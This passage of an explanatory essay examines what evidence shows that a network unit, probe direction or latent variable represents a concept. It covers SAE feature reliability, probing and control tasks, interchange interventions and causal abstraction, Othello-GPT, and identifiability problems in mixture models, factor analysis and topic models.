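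A stricter version fixed the w's at random values and trained only the thresholds and the d's. About 30 per cent of its features still had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7, which fits the earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that people see patterns in random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a positive review, and used it to classify texts. The accuracy was 0.65 with random w's and 0.70 with normal training. So training the w's improves the features, but most of the accuracy on this task doesn't depend on it.

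Random networks raise a similar problem. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and others, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still got plausible descriptions of the features. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even a random network gives similar activations to different occurrences of the word "tree", so a feature can track the word without the network having learned anything about trees.

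### Training the dictionary again

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call this stability, a term Hu and colleagues use for a different property, measured within a single dictionary. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

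The features in the smaller group fired less often and mostly tracked the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for the reliable features. Removing them also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the reliable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to allow for how rarely they fire.

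Even so, the unreliable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, a network might represent the time of year as a position on a circle. One dictionary might have features centred on January, May and September, and another on March, July and November. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature reappears, but both dictionaries describe the same circle. It would then make more sense to test whether the whole plane containing the circle corresponds to the time of year than to test any one feature.

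Agreement may be much lower in other networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between paired features from different seeds, in networks that solve physics equations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a feature as shared only if both its w and its d match, so the two versions are more likely to fire on the same inputs. But a feature for tree-like outlines could pass any of these tests, so reappearing in every run doesn't show that a feature stands for trees.

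### More candidates, more chance matches

A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a tree feature will find some good matches by luck. Suppose a test has 20 pictures, half of them of trees, and each unit fires at random on half of all pictures. Each unit then has a 0.13 per cent chance of being right on at least 17 pictures. We would expect 0.7 units to do this well among 512 such neurons, and 95 among 73,728 such features. On 20 new pictures, these features would average only 10 right answers, so Oikarinen's advice about using fresh data applies here too. But new pictures from the same collection won't reveal that a feature responds to green foliage rather than trees, and a larger dictionary is also likely to contain more features of this kind.

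Fitting a direction means choosing from even more candidates. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, some direction and threshold will almost always separate 2,305 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Combining features gives even more ways to match a concept. Hu and colleagues used HowNet, a database in which experts have tagged words with basic meanings such as "morning". For each meaning, they searched all layers for the single feature that best matched the tagged words. The average F1 was between 0.31 and 0.35, depending on the model. They then added features one at a time as long as F1 rose, which raised the average to between 0.78 and 0.82, with 54 to 62 features per meaning. For "morning", 40 features from Gemma-2-2B together fired on all 113 tagged words and on 20 others, including "sunset" and "cryptanalysis".

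Hu and colleagues conclude that networks build human concepts out of finer components, but some of the match could be luck, because their search had about 3.8 million features to choose from in this model. Suppose a million of those each fired on just two words, picked at random from HowNet's 123,000. About 1,800 of them would fire on a "morning" word by chance, and 113 of these could together cover all 113 words on the list while adding 113 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.67. The real combination reached 0.92 with far fewer features, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. Measuring how much it does explain would require running the same search on shuffled word lists, because the best single feature is too low a baseline for a combination of dozens.

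## Does the network use what the unit carries?

A unit can carry information about trees without the rest of the network using it. Removing a unit, as Bau and colleagues did with their tree units, shows whether the network depends on it, but not what the unit represents for the rest of the network. Researchers use probes to measure what information a layer contains. They copy internal values from one run of the network into another to find out how later layers use that information.

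### Why a successful probe proves little

Suppose a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a picture shows a tree, and is right 97 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pixels contain the same information. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about anything. If T is whether there is a tree, X is the picture and R is the layer's activations, then

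I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that no two sentences produce the same activations in the language model BERT. In principle, one could then work back from the activations to the sentence, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it gives different inputs different activations.

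A network can make information easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, but the decrypted version is much more useful to a reader without the key. Baker and colleagues give an example from biology. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder, which only weights its inputs and adds them up, can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals further.

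Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure the information that a limited family of probes, V, can extract:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

This is like the earlier formula for mutual information, except that it measures the uncertainty that remains with the best probe in V. If V contains every possible function, the two formulas agree. If V contains only linear probes, a late layer can hold more usable information about trees than the pixels do. Whether a layer "encodes" trees therefore depends on the family of probes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which family to choose.

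### Has the probe just learned the task?

The more flexible a probe is, the more of the work it can do itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to check for this. Their probes had to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

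| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons predicts parts of speech slightly better than the linear probe, but it predicts meaningless labels almost as well. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar.

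A control task for a "tree" probe could randomly sort kinds of object into two groups, such as oaks and buses in one and spruces and lamps in the other. If a probe learned this grouping as easily as it learned "tree", the layer would probably distinguish the kinds of object without grouping the trees together.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this approach. They argue that if the aim is to measure information, extracting a property is no different from learning the task, and the most accurate probe always gives the best estimate. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people memorise much of a language too. The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity may therefore just mean that a layer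 makes individual words easy to identify.

This affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and colleagues later addressed this by also giving the probe a context-free representation of the word and measuring only what the layer adds. With this method, the first layer's lead for broad parts of speech shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

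A baseline can also show that a representation adds little to what a simpler one provides. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech at 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, but a probe on word vectors that ignore context reduced it to 0.39. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than those vectors.

None of these refinements shows that the later layers use the information.

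### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention tests use more directly. A simplified version of a network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is enough to explain how it works. The network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and treats them as two pairs. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Its hidden neurons are

n₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), n₂ = f(x₂ − x₁), n₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), n₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)

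where f turns negative numbers into zero. The sum n₁ + n₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and n₃ + n₄ does the same for the other pair. The rest of the network computes y = |(n₁ + n₂) − (n₃ + n₄)| and answers "yes" if y is 0.

Suppose a researcher thinks that n₁ and n₂ together represent whether the first pair matches. The test goes as follows:

1. Run a base input, 1, 1, 1, 0, in which only the first pair matches. The hidden activations are 0, 0, 1, 0, and the answer is "no".
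2. Run a source input, 1, 0, 0, 0, in which only the other pair matches. The hidden activations are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the answer is again "no".
3. Run the base input again, but replace n₁ and n₂ with their values from the source run. The hidden activations are now 1, 0, 1, 0, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes".
4. Compare this with the hypothesis. If n₁ and n₂ represent whether the first pair matches, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched, and answer "yes". It does.

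Both of the original runs gave "no", so copying the neurons can't simply have transferred the source run's answer. Ablation would have been less informative, because it shows that the neurons matter but not what they represent. Setting n₁ and n₂ to zero makes the network treat every first pair as matching, which lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent.

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the prediction. The toy network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source. Copying both neurons gives the predicted answer in all 256 pairs. Copying n₁ alone does so in 168 (66 per cent), and copying nothing does so in 128 (50 per cent). So n₁ is only part of the representation, which is another reason to test groups of neurons as well as single ones.

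Nobody can try every combination in a large network, so researchers sample inputs at random, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes. It also points out that the test assumes different variables occupy separate neurons, which may be false in real networks.

### Causal abstraction

A high IIA is evidence that the network carries out a proposed algorithm, here "check each pair, then compare the results". The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, and let i be an intervention on the network. A map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and a map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

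τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. In the toy network, τ translates n₁ and n₂ into "match" if they are equal and "no match" otherwise.

The maps must meet further conditions for a variable in the algorithm to correspond to a particular part of the network. In a constructive abstraction, each variable has its own set of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two sets. Some neurons may belong to no set, as the definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes explicit. To allow for directions as well as neurons, researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, then look for sets of these coordinates instead of sets of neurons. The conversion must preserve all the information in the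 activations, so that an altered state can be converted back.

Unlike a label that someone merely attaches to a node, the claim that n₁ and n₂ represent whether the first pair matches predicts the network's answer in 256 situations, and this test could have shown the prediction to be wrong.

### Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that Li and others trained in 2022 to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. The network still learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games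 for it to have memorised them.

Li and others trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one per board. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might merely record the list of moves. A probe that learned the rules during its own training could then compute the board's state from the moves, even if the network never did.

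Editing the activations can help to test whether the network uses its representation of the board. Suppose Black opens a game of Othello with F5. The disc on E5 turns black, and White can now play D6, F4 or F6. A researcher then alters the activations so that, according to the probe, E5 is white. On the edited board F6 is no longer legal, but C5, E3 and G5 are. If the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, its predictions should change to match the edited board. No real game leads to this board, so memorised games wouldn't help the network predict these moves.

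Li and others made edits of this kind, including some that produced impossible boards, and the network's predictions mostly changed to match the edited boards. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses the information, because editing a record of moves that only the probe could interpret would not have changed the predictions in this way.

The earlier successful probes had been non-linear, and linear ones had done much worse. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if the labels are "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent" instead of "black" and "white". Because the players alternate, a disc that stays black switches between these labels with every move. Working out its colour means combining the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The network therefore does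 encode the board linearly, but by which player owns each disc relative to the turn, not by the colours used to label the original probes.

### Pathways that the network doesn't normally use

When a researcher doesn't know which direction to copy, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn one. It copies only the part of the activations that lies along a direction d of length 1:

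h_new = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) d

Training adjusts d until the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. But a direction can pass this test without being one that the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and others, illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. Suppose the first neuron is 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise, but nothing later depends on it. The second is always 0, and the third is 1 for a tree. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third:

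| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture without a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture with a tree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No tree, with neuron 3 copied from the tree run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No tree, with the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 copied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last two interventions have the same effect on the output, but only neuron 3 affects the output in ordinary runs. Intervening along the halfway direction changes the output because it uses information from neuron 1, which does not affect the output, to activate neuron 2, which normally carries no information.

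*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests two ways to detect the problem. One is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and check whether the effect remains. In the example, this leaves neuron 2, and copying neuron 2 alone has no effect. The other is to compare how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs, and in the example neuron 2 doesn't vary at all.

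Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions, though they say the examples advanced the field. The dispute is partly about the definition, but the toy case still shows that getting the right output isn't enough to establish that the network uses a direction.

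*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that alignment maps can produce false causal relations even when they are restricted to rotations. It gives the example of a language model with an extra neuron that has no effect on the output. Intervening on a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's direction for grammatical number makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. As in the tree example, the intervention moves information from an inert part of the network into a part that affects the output.

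Copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the layer's whole state, a strange result that *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. In another study, copying a single direction for sentiment had 109.8 per cent of the effect of copying the whole state.

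Their explanation is that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined move the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, the halfway direction has an effect of 1, the direction perpendicular to it, which raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2, has an effect of −1, and neuron 3 has an effect of 1. These add up to 1, the effect of replacing all three neurons. But some directions have effects of up to about 2.1, and a training objective that rewards larger effects will favour them.

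Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective. Just before the output of one small model, ordinary DAS had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, directions trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input came close to it. Inside the network, ordinary DAS had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. They recommend comparing every learned direction with whole-state copying, which involves no training. This comparison catches inflated effects, but it misses misleading directions that have exactly the right effect, such as the halfway direction in the tree example.

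### Any algorithm in any network?

The problem gets worse if the map between network and algorithm can be non-linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this on the same task of comparing two pairs, using a circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later depends on it. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in a single step from all four inputs and copies to the output. The circuit never computes whether the other pair matches.

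We can define a new variable, B₂, that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree, which happens exactly when the other pair matches. Described in terms of D₁ and B₂, the circuit passes every test for the two-step algorithm, because the definition of B₂ supplies the step that the circuit is missing. For instance, changing D₁ while holding B₂ fixed requires changing D₂ as well, so the output changes as predicted, even though D₁ itself has no effect on the output.

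Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. The most important are that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for every layer and every output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output. Roughly speaking, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and output new activations that produce that answer.

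They also trained such maps on real networks. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Kristi is giving something to Juana, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, IIA reached 100 per cent even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the variables seemed harder to find in the last layer of a network trained to compare pairs of inputs, but that difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

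As with probes, a powerful map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, but restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks represent things linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that representations are linear because linear maps followed the language model's real ability during training more closely than nonlinear maps did, but they can't justify this inference formally. *Parasite Features* also shows that linearity isn't a complete safeguard.

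Testing on new cases is a more promising restriction. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, IIA was low. (Some of their other maps did work on new inputs of the same kind, so a test set has to differ from the training data in a way that matters.)

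*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also argues that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to allow. Under this approach, a map is acceptable if it predicts the results of new interventions, beyond those used to construct it, so a map that works like a lookup table would fail. Philosophers faced a similar question decades ago. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, but "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

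### Which accounts of content do these tests bear on?

Probes are relevant mainly to information accounts such as Dretske's. Goldstein and Levinstein connect interventions with Fodor's 1975 requirement that representations have causal powers. Interventions are also relevant to Harding's criterion of use, Yetman's causal condition and Millikan's account. But Millikan, Neander and Shea all appeal to what training selected or stabilised, which examining only the finished network can't reveal.

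Interchange interventions don't solve the disjunction problem either. Suppose the network answers "tree" whenever the earlier unit, which fires on trees in leaf and on hedges, is active. Copying the unit's value from a picture of an oak into a picture of a lamp-post changes the answer to "tree". This result fits the hypotheses that the unit represents trees and that it represents green foliage equally well. Copying the value from a picture of a hedge separates the two. If the unit represents trees, the answer for the lamp-post should stay "not a tree", but it changes to "tree", as the foliage hypothesis predicts.

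The foliage hypothesis will therefore get the higher IIA, because it includes the network's mistakes in the algorithm. Strict causal abstraction requires including them, since the algorithm has to reproduce the network's output on every input. A researcher who wants to call the response to the hedge an error has to accept that "tree" is an imperfect match and justify that label by the unit's function. An IIA below 100 per cent could then mean that the unit sometimes misrepresents hedges, or that the researcher has chosen the wrong unit.

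## What fixes the meaning of a node in a probabilistic model?

In a probabilistic model, an observed node is connected to the world by its data, not by its name. If a rain gauge feeds the "rain" node in the garden model, the node's value depends on rain because the gauge's reading does. No instrument feeds a latent node, so it can be connected to the world only through the observed nodes.

### Nodes with an instrument

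A rain gauge can miss a storm if leaves block its funnel, and it can register rain on a dry day if a sprinkler fills it. In the second case, the readings fit "rain or sprinkler water" better than "rain", just as the tree unit's firings fit a mixed category. But people installed the gauge to measure rain, so the dry-day reading is an error for the same reason that the ring of Dretske's faulty doorbell is. If the sprinkler always wets the gauge, rain will seem to accompany the sprinkler, and the model's calculations won't reveal that the gauge is at fault. The householder can find the fault without knowing anything about the model, by putting a second gauge out of the sprinkler's reach.

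A variable also stays connected to the instrument that measures it when its name is lost. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a recording of twelve channels from a car's internal network, only six of which are named. One unnamed channel records the car's acceleration along the road. Its values track that acceleration whether or not the person reading the file knows it, and someone with access to the car could find out by tracing the channel to its sensor.

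### Nodes without one

Suppose the householder's diary records everything except the season. It fixes only three numbers about rain and the sprinkler: the chance of rain (0.3), the chance that the sprinkler runs (0.25) and the chance of both (0.05). The season node and its two arrows need eleven numbers. The columns for wetness and slipperiness don't help determine these eleven, because in this model they depend on the season only through rain and the sprinkler.

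Many other latent nodes therefore fit the diary equally well. One has two values. Under the first, which has probability 0.25, the sprinkler runs and the chance of rain is 1/5. Under the second, the sprinkler is off and the chance of rain is 1/3. This node only copies the state of the sprinkler, but it fits the diary perfectly, and we could still label it "season".

Richer data can remove much of this freedom, but one kind survives any amount of data. For example, the heights of the plants in a park might follow a mixture of two bell curves:

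p(x) = π N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − π) N(x; μ₂, σ₂)

Here π is the share of plants in the first component, and the μ's and σ's are the average height and spread of each component. Suppose the best fit puts 30 per cent of the plants in the first component, with an average height of 2 metres, and 70 per cent in the second, with an average of 12 metres. Swapping the components only changes the order of the two terms, so every possible set of heights is exactly as likely as before. If someone labelled the components "shrub" and "tree" before fitting the model, the trees may well end up under "shrub". A mixture with K components can be ordered in K! ways, which is 24 for four components and over 3.6 million for ten.

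Swapping causes trouble for programs that average over many plausible settings. A program that visits both orders equally often will report an average height of 7 metres for each component. Requiring the first component to have the smaller average removes the ambiguity. This rule works because the heights come from a tape measure, so we know that the second component contains tall plants. Calling it "tree" is a further claim, since it could include tall hedges and leave out saplings. Testing that claim requires an answer key, as it does for a hidden unit.

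### Rotating a factor away

Factor analysis, which originated in the study of mental tests, has a worse ambiguity. Tuazon, Olea and Juayong (2026), in *FactorFlow*, set out the standard model:

X = μ + LF + ε

X is a person's list of test scores, μ is the list of averages, F contains the latent factors and ε is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The matrix L contains the loadings, which give the strength of the relation between each test and each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariances between the scores are

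Σ = LL′ + Ψ

where L′ is L with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ contains the unexplained variances. Now replace L with LR, where R is any rotation. Since RR′ leaves everything unchanged,

(LR)(LR)′ + Ψ = LRR′L′ + Ψ = LL′ + Ψ

Here is an invented example with six tests. The last two columns are the first two rotated by 45 degrees, so A = 0.71 × (verbal + spatial) and B = 0.71 × (spatial − verbal).

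| Test | Verbal | Spatial | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Analogies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block puzzles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Map reading | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Mazes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first pair of factors gives a correlation between vocabulary and block puzzles of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The second pair gives 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, and the two pairs also give the same values for the other correlations. But neither factor in the second pair is verbal ability. Factor A looks like general ability, and factor B looks like a leaning towards spatial tasks over verbal ones. If someone is one unit above average in verbal ability and one unit below in spatial ability, the second description gives them exactly average general ability and a strong verbal leaning.

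In practice, researchers choose a rotation that gives loadings they can interpret. The varimax method picks factors whose squared loadings vary as much as possible across tests, which here would be the verbal and spatial pair. Choosing factors for tidiness doesn't show which pair causes people's scores. Tuazon and colleagues cite a textbook's "WOW" criterion, by which a factor model is good if it makes sense to the researcher. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) mention psychology's factor models when they ask how anyone could rigorously justify a choice of concepts, and they propose conditions under which two models' latent variables must agree.

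### What picks out the axes

The correlations in the example determine the plane that the two factors span, but not the axes within it. Latent variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine them, and several kinds of assumption can make them identifiable.

A researcher can settle the rotation by fixing a loading. Setting vocabulary's spatial loading to zero leaves only one rotation, apart from the signs of the factors. That rotation turns the first pair of factors by 14 degrees and gives block puzzles a verbal loading of 0.39. Setting the verbal loading of block puzzles to zero instead gives vocabulary a spatial loading of 0.39. Both models fit equally well, so the factors depend on which loading the researcher sets to zero.

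Fixing more loadings than necessary makes the assumption testable. Suppose the researcher lets the two factors correlate, but allows the first three tests to load only on the verbal factor and the others only on the spatial one. The correlation between analogies and mazes must then equal 0.12 × 0.12/0.32 = 0.045, given the other three correlations that pair vocabulary or analogies with block puzzles or mazes. In the example it is 0, so a large enough sample would count against these factors.

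Non-Gaussian factors also help. If verbal and spatial ability are independent and both follow bell curves, rotating the axes doesn't change their joint distribution. But if each ability is equally likely to be +1 or −1, factor A is 0 whenever the two abilities differ, and factor B is 0 whenever they match. A and B are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because exactly one of them is always 0. A method that requires independent factors would therefore reject them. A 1994 theorem on linear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from their mixtures, turns this idea into a general guarantee.

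An auxiliary variable is an extra observed quantity, such as the school each person attends, that changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose verbal and spatial ability are uncorrelated within each of two schools. Verbal ability has a variance of 1 in the first school and 4 in the second, while spatial ability has a variance of 1 in both. Then A and B are uncorrelated in the first school but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Only the original axes give uncorrelated factors in both schools. This argument requires the loadings to be the same in both. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states more generally that changes between environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts what may change.

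An intervention can also pick out a factor. Suppose a reading course raises verbal ability by one unit and leaves spatial ability unchanged. Average scores then rise by the loadings in the "Verbal" column: 0.8 on vocabulary, 0.7 on reading, 0.6 on analogies, 0.2 on block puzzles, 0.1 on map reading and 0 on mazes. In terms of the other pair of factors, the same course raises A by 0.71 and lowers B by 0.71. The result therefore picks out the verbal factor only if we assume that the course changes a single factor. Under the same assumption, a course that raised verbal and spatial ability equally would pick out general ability.

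### When the mixing isn't linear

Images and text rarely depend linearly on latent variables. Researchers who study such data look for a disentangled representation, in which changing one underlying factor, such as an object's position, changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning such a representation from unlabelled data alone is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

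Suppose that z is a list of at least two independent factors, and that a picture x depends on z in some arbitrary way. The theorem guarantees infinitely many reversible functions f with these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Changing any single entry of z changes every entry of f(z), almost everywhere. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

For Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation like the one above. For factors with other distributions, f can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. Non-Gaussian factors no longer help because the mixing can now be nonlinear, which makes this stretching possible.

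A new model can use f(z) as its latent variables and undo f before producing the picture. This model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities, but its latent variables completely mix up the old ones. A method that uses only pictures can't distinguish the two models, so whatever representation it learns is mixed up relative to at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models, using six methods, seven image datasets, six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. All the methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few latent variables and reconstructs the data from them. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised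 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

Most later work gets around the theorem by adding information or assumptions. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists interventions, time order, several views of the same thing, and restrictions on how the latent variables relate. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises results from 2022 and 2023 in which the researcher doesn't need to know which variable each intervention changed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) states that in its linear model neither the latent variables nor the causal graph among them is identifiable without further assumptions, and uses interventions in different environments to recover both.

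*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) compares how the latent variables change over time at different values of an auxiliary variable. The unknown mixing is the same at every value, so its contribution cancels out. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) instead requires each latent variable to have a distinct effect on a subset of the observed variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) does not require interventions on single variables, as long as the causal mechanisms change enough between environments.

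Even the successful results leave the order of the latent variables undetermined, and usually their scale too. A theorem of this kind identifies the axes but not the concept each one represents. It could establish that the second latent variable is verbal ability, perhaps rescaled or with its sign reversed, only if we already knew that verbal ability was among the true causes.

### Asking people about topics

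Topic models were an early test case for whether latent variables have nameable meanings. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities for words. Nobody specifies the topics in advance. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) observed in *Reading Tea Leaves* that users nevertheless took topics to be meaningful, while the usual evaluations measured only how well a model predicts new documents.

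They fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the shares of topics in a document as nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) lets them vary together, and probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about them. Eight paid workers then did each of two kinds of task:

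- Word intrusion: the worker sees a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, which is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing succeeds one time in six.
- Topic intrusion: the worker sees the title and opening of a document with four topics, three of which the model gives the largest shares of the document, and has to pick the fourth.

One topic consisted of "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", and workers easily found its intruder. Another consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic.

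The CTM generally predicted new documents best. Of the models compared, it gave the highest average log-likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, and ranked the words that occurred highest in five. But its topics did worst in the workers' tests, and LDA's usually did best. The CTM's advantage over LDA in prediction was also small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.387 and LDA's was −7.427, so the CTM gave the words that occurred about 4 per cent more probability. Chang and colleagues suggest that the word test may put the CTM at a disadvantage, because an intruder can come from a closely related topic.

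A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a latent variable means something to people. A good word intrusion score is also limited evidence, since it depends on only five words. It shows that the words belong together but doesn't test any particular name for them. The topic intrusion test comes closer to testing correspondence because it checks whether the model assigns topics to the same documents people would. It covers only the largest topics in each document, so it could miss many documents that contain a little of a topic.

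### Naming factors in psychology

Psychologists have faced the same problem for over a century. Charles Spearman explained the correlations among mental tests by a single general ability, while Louis Thurstone, in the 1930s, rotated the factors and reported several separate abilities. Part of their disagreement was over the same kind of choice as the one between the two pairs of columns in the table of loadings, and the correlations in that table cannot settle it.

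Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct such as verbal ability gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. We can check whether a factor is named correctly by testing those connections. For instance, if the vocabulary, reading and analogies tests were all written and timed, the first factor might be reading speed rather than verbal ability. A spoken vocabulary test without a time limit should load heavily on the factor if it is verbal ability, but hardly at all if it is reading speed. Showing a tree unit bare winter trees and hedges tests it in the same way.

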